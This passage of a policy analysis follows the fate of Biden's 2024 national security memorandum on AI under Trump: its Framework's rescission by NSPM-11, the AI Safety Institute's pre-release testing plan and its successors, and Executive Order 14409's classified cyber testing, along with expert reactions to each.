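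Pugh worried instead that the limits could be too strict. Pugh argued that China would not respect American guardrails, so officials should keep checking that the lists did not unduly restrict useful AI. Pugh did not name a use that the Framework wrongly blocked, and it is hard to find one among the nine prohibitions. The assessments and tests would have taken time, but the waivers and the research exemption reduced that burden.

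### The rules under Trump

The memorandum and the Framework formally remained in force after Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. The deadline for adopting the minimum practices came three months later, so they could bind agencies for little more than thirteen months, all under Trump. That same month, OMB rescinded the civilian guidance whose lists the Framework had borrowed. It is unclear how closely agencies followed the Framework in this period or whether any department published a total of its waivers.

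NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and the Framework on 5 June 2026, with immediate effect. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires agencies to test them. It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. But it has no list of high-impact uses, no required check for discrimination and no inventory. It also provides for waivers, but these let an agency keep a contract with a company that it would otherwise have to drop.

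In the imaginary immigration example, NSPM-11 would require the agency to test whether the software worked, and would forbid surveillance that was already unlawful. It would not itself require the agency to compare error rates across groups or weigh the benefits against the harm to visa holders. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that no framework had replaced the old one and that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States also have rights. NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, without limiting this to citizens, so the phrase may have little legal effect. But immigration agencies mostly deal with noncitizens, who would be harmed if officials took the wording literally.

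In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House defended the change by saying that the Biden memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The charge about mandates has some basis, since the Framework directed chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance. The charge about vendors is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which called for simpler procurement so that the government could choose from a wide range of AI systems.

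Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, offered a better defence of NSPM-11 in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where they assessed it separately for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argued that it requires speed and safeguards together, and that the government is to build its own capacity to test the systems it buys. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

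Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, didn't see a dramatic break either, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. These judgements are largely accurate for military testing and command responsibility, but much less so for the rules on domestic surveillance and immigration, because the Framework's specific duties in those areas disappeared.

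Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even saw NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution, but was comparing it with Trump's earlier AI directives, not with Biden's Framework.

NSPM-11 also weakened a limit from outside the government. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen pointed out that this leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful.

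That summer, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* covered a different part of NSPM-11, the order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. It called for clearer definitions and did not discuss the loss of the Framework. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. In the article's example, a drone swarm is sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

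The rules for other uses depend on a policy that NSPM-11 ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to produce by 3 September 2026. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, OMB's current civilian guidance. If the drafters took that seriously, they would restore a high-impact category and some minimum practices, and would come closer to the single baseline that Patel and Toomey asked for in 2023. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Biden's memorandum required the Framework to be public as far as feasible, but NSPM-11 does not require the Framework's replacement to be public.

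## What did the memorandum ask of the AI Safety Institute, AI companies and allies?

The Framework covered AI that security agencies used, while Section 3.3 of the memorandum covered commercial models, which outsiders might use to build weapons or hack computer networks. The White House wanted government experts to test the most advanced models before release, but companies could refuse. Just Security's contributors wrote little about this plan and much more about the memorandum's approach to China, allies and international law.

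### Who was to test what

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for AI developers and put it in charge of unclassified testing. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute was to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and to test for "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. Where appropriate, the tests would also cover discrimination, privacy and other civil rights risks.

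Some risks are hard to test without classified information. For example, an evaluator who does not know how a nuclear weapon works cannot tell whether a model's advice on building one is sound. The memorandum therefore assigned testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and classified testing of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency (NSA). The AI Safety Institute would run unclassified tests for chemical and biological risks and help plan classified ones, with safeguards so that nobody mistook them for weapons research.

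| Body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue testing guidance; develop or recommend benchmarks of general ability | 22 April 2025 |
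| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 |
| The institute and the Energy Department, separately | Send the president a first annual report on their findings | 21 July 2025 |

The institute's first tests had to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and a model's ability to automate the development of other models with the same dangerous capabilities. The institute would send its findings, with any suggested fixes, to the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies as appropriate. Agencies that ran their own safety tests had 30 days to share the results with the institute, subject to secrecy rules. If one of them decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally be the one to tell the developer.

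The testing guidance for companies had to explain how to measure dangerous capabilities, prevent misuse and check that the preventive measures worked. It also had to address more ordinary harms, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

All of this was "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute could not make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of their own red-team tests, but Trump rescinded it before any of the deadlines in the table.

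### Reactions to the testing plan

None of the ten contributors to Just Security's October 2024 symposium mentioned the institute by name. Brandon Pugh came closest, saying that a "non-national security entity" at the Commerce Department would coordinate many of the memorandum's requirements. Pugh saw a role for this work but worried that it might hold back innovation. His think tank, R Street, published *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* on the day of the memorandum. The piece listed the institute's new duties, including possible findings that a model endangered the public, and advised readers to watch the institute's growing security role carefully, especially given Commerce's involvement.

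Neither comment explained what Commerce might get wrong. The memorandum had already assigned the most secret tests to the NSA and the Energy Department. It also barred the institute from judging whether a model suited the government's own national security work, leaving that decision to the agency that wanted to use the model. A civilian tester also has a clear advantage, because outside scientists can check unclassified methods.

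Ashley Deeks approved of the classified part of the plan, and counted the NSA's cyber testing among the memorandum's "valuable requirements".

Justin Hendrix was struck by how much the government relied on "voluntary" testing and "partnerships". The memorandum acknowledged that the recent shift in AI had happened mostly outside government, and Hendrix concluded that the government was merely "a facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer" and did not control the technology. Pugh feared that officials would burden the industry, while Hendrix doubted that they could direct it at all. Hendrix's view fits the memorandum's testing provisions better, because a company that found the tests burdensome could decline them.

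### China, allies and international law

The contributors disagreed more sharply about strategy. Brianna Rosen objected that the memorandum, like national security adviser Jake Sullivan's speech presenting it, still assumed that the United States must "win the competition for the 21st century". Rosen thought this language would make it harder to cooperate with China and other countries, and that global governance of AI could not be achieved without such cooperation.

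Keith Dear, writing from Britain, thought allies should hope for an American victory. In Dear's view, the worst outcome for democracies was for the Chinese Communist Party or another autocracy to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across the board) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds it). If such a system could also improve itself, democracies might never catch up. Dear compared the memorandum's plan to the American nuclear umbrella, which shields other countries from blackmail.

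Dear's case for winning is strong if the first country to build such a system would keep its lead, and Rosen's bridges would then matter less. If rivals would soon catch up, every country would have to live with the others' systems, so a habit of cooperation would be valuable. Neither contributor had space to argue which is more likely.

Dear was also alarmed on the allies' behalf. The memorandum promised "equitable" access to AI's benefits, which is not the same as equal access. Dear noted that Britain helped build the F-35 fighter as a top-tier partner but did not get the same access to critical information as the United States. Dear expected a wider gap with advanced AI, and thought American companies would probably benefit from privileged access too. Allies would be safer from China but much weaker in any negotiation with the United States. Deeks pointed to a provision on developing and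 deploying AI jointly with close allies, which might have narrowed the gap, but it only required American agencies to evaluate whether this was feasible.

Bill Drexel shared Dear's concern about China but doubted the methods. He welcomed the memorandum's support for domestic computing capacity and its measures against espionage, including a 180-day deadline for intelligence officials to identify weak points in the AI supply chain. But he thought American diplomacy on AI involved too much talk about norms, standards and risks. China was offering poorer countries skills and infrastructure, which might give it more influence over the norms.

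Drexel also objected to the memorandum's heavy emphasis on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Drexel argued that many of the most useful military applications of AI so far had little to do with these models, and wanted more support for other tools. Dear's argument, by contrast, depended entirely on what frontier models might eventually do.

Thompson Chengeta thought the memorandum's norms were too weak. It endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement led by the United States. Chengeta wanted the United States to lead negotiations on a framework convention on military AI, with binding protocols on particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. The memorandum also referred to international law without naming the relevant branches, such as human rights law and the law on when states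 may use force.

Chengeta's most precise objection was that the declaration tells states to "minimize unintended bias", while human rights law requires them to eliminate discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. This is a fair criticism of the declaration, but less so of the memorandum, which Chengeta credited with recognising that AI can lead to unlawful discrimination. The case for a treaty is harder to assess, because Chengeta did not discuss how to persuade rival military powers to join one. Drexel would presumably have seen the negotiations as more talk, but the two proposals are compatible, since a country that helps others build their AI industries might find it easier to persuade them to sign.

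### What became of the institute

The institute had begun pre-release testing before the memorandum. It and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and then OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In January 2025 the institute published a second draft of guidance on managing the misuse of advanced models. It is hard to tell how many of its other tasks it completed, partly because the memorandum did not require anyone to publish the annual reports to the president.

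In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as a reform under Trump's direction. The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work continued. The centre remained the industry's main contact in government, and its task list, which SSTI reproduced, included voluntary agreements with developers.

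In May 2026 the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The centre therefore had agreements with five leading American developers, more than it needed to meet the 2024 target of testing two models.

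The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered a switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", according to the White House, and by late October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current duties. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples leave out autonomy and civil rights, which the memorandum included. New duties include looking for hidden back doors in adversaries' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

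Some of the work the memorandum called for is still under way. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. In October 2026 Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

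The centre's independence is now in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on 8 November that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum, Trump signed an order that set up a second channel for testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted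 partners", which they may choose with officials.

| | The memorandum (2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests; NSA and the Energy Department for classified cyber and nuclear tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director designates models |
| Risks | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, autonomy and others | Advanced cyber capabilities |
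| Access before release | No fixed period | Up to 30 days |
| Legal force on companies | None: testing was voluntary | None: the framework is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory licensing |

The order moved the lead towards the security agencies, as Pugh might have preferred. It requires them only to consult Commerce, through NIST, and does not name the centre. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new assessments to draw on the centre's existing evaluations, which also cover biological and chemical risks. The government's testing is therefore broader than the order alone suggests.

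Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials completed the framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Companies that met officials at the White House on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Campus Technology noted in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the White House itself announced no agreements.

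The public could read the memorandum's testing plan, but the new framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework's benchmarks and threshold are classified. The framework itself is not, but an official told The Next Web that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. That is a strange gap, because testing before release is more valuable for open models, which a developer cannot recall once people have copies.

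Just Security does not appear to have published a comparable set of expert reactions to the order, but Rosen, by then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, commented on it in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien). Rosen welcomed the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying powerful models as steps towards a more systematic approach, but noted that the order did not explain what would make a model "covered" or how much the public would learn. Rosen wanted secrecy balanced with transparency and oversight by Congress. A colleague, Theo Bearman, argued that the test should include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research autonomously. Most of these capabilities were on the 2024 list.

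Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly judged the order a good start that needed more robust policy to support it. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Rosen had made a similar complaint in 2024 about agencies judging their own work. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, which already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

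Joe O'Brien, Rosen's co-author, raised a problem with both schemes. AI companies use their most capable models internally first, sometimes long before release, and may never release some of them. The memorandum's two-model target applied only to tests before public release, and the 2026 order provides 30 days of access before a planned release to partners. O'Brien wanted the NSA to assess powerful internal models whatever the company plans to do with them.
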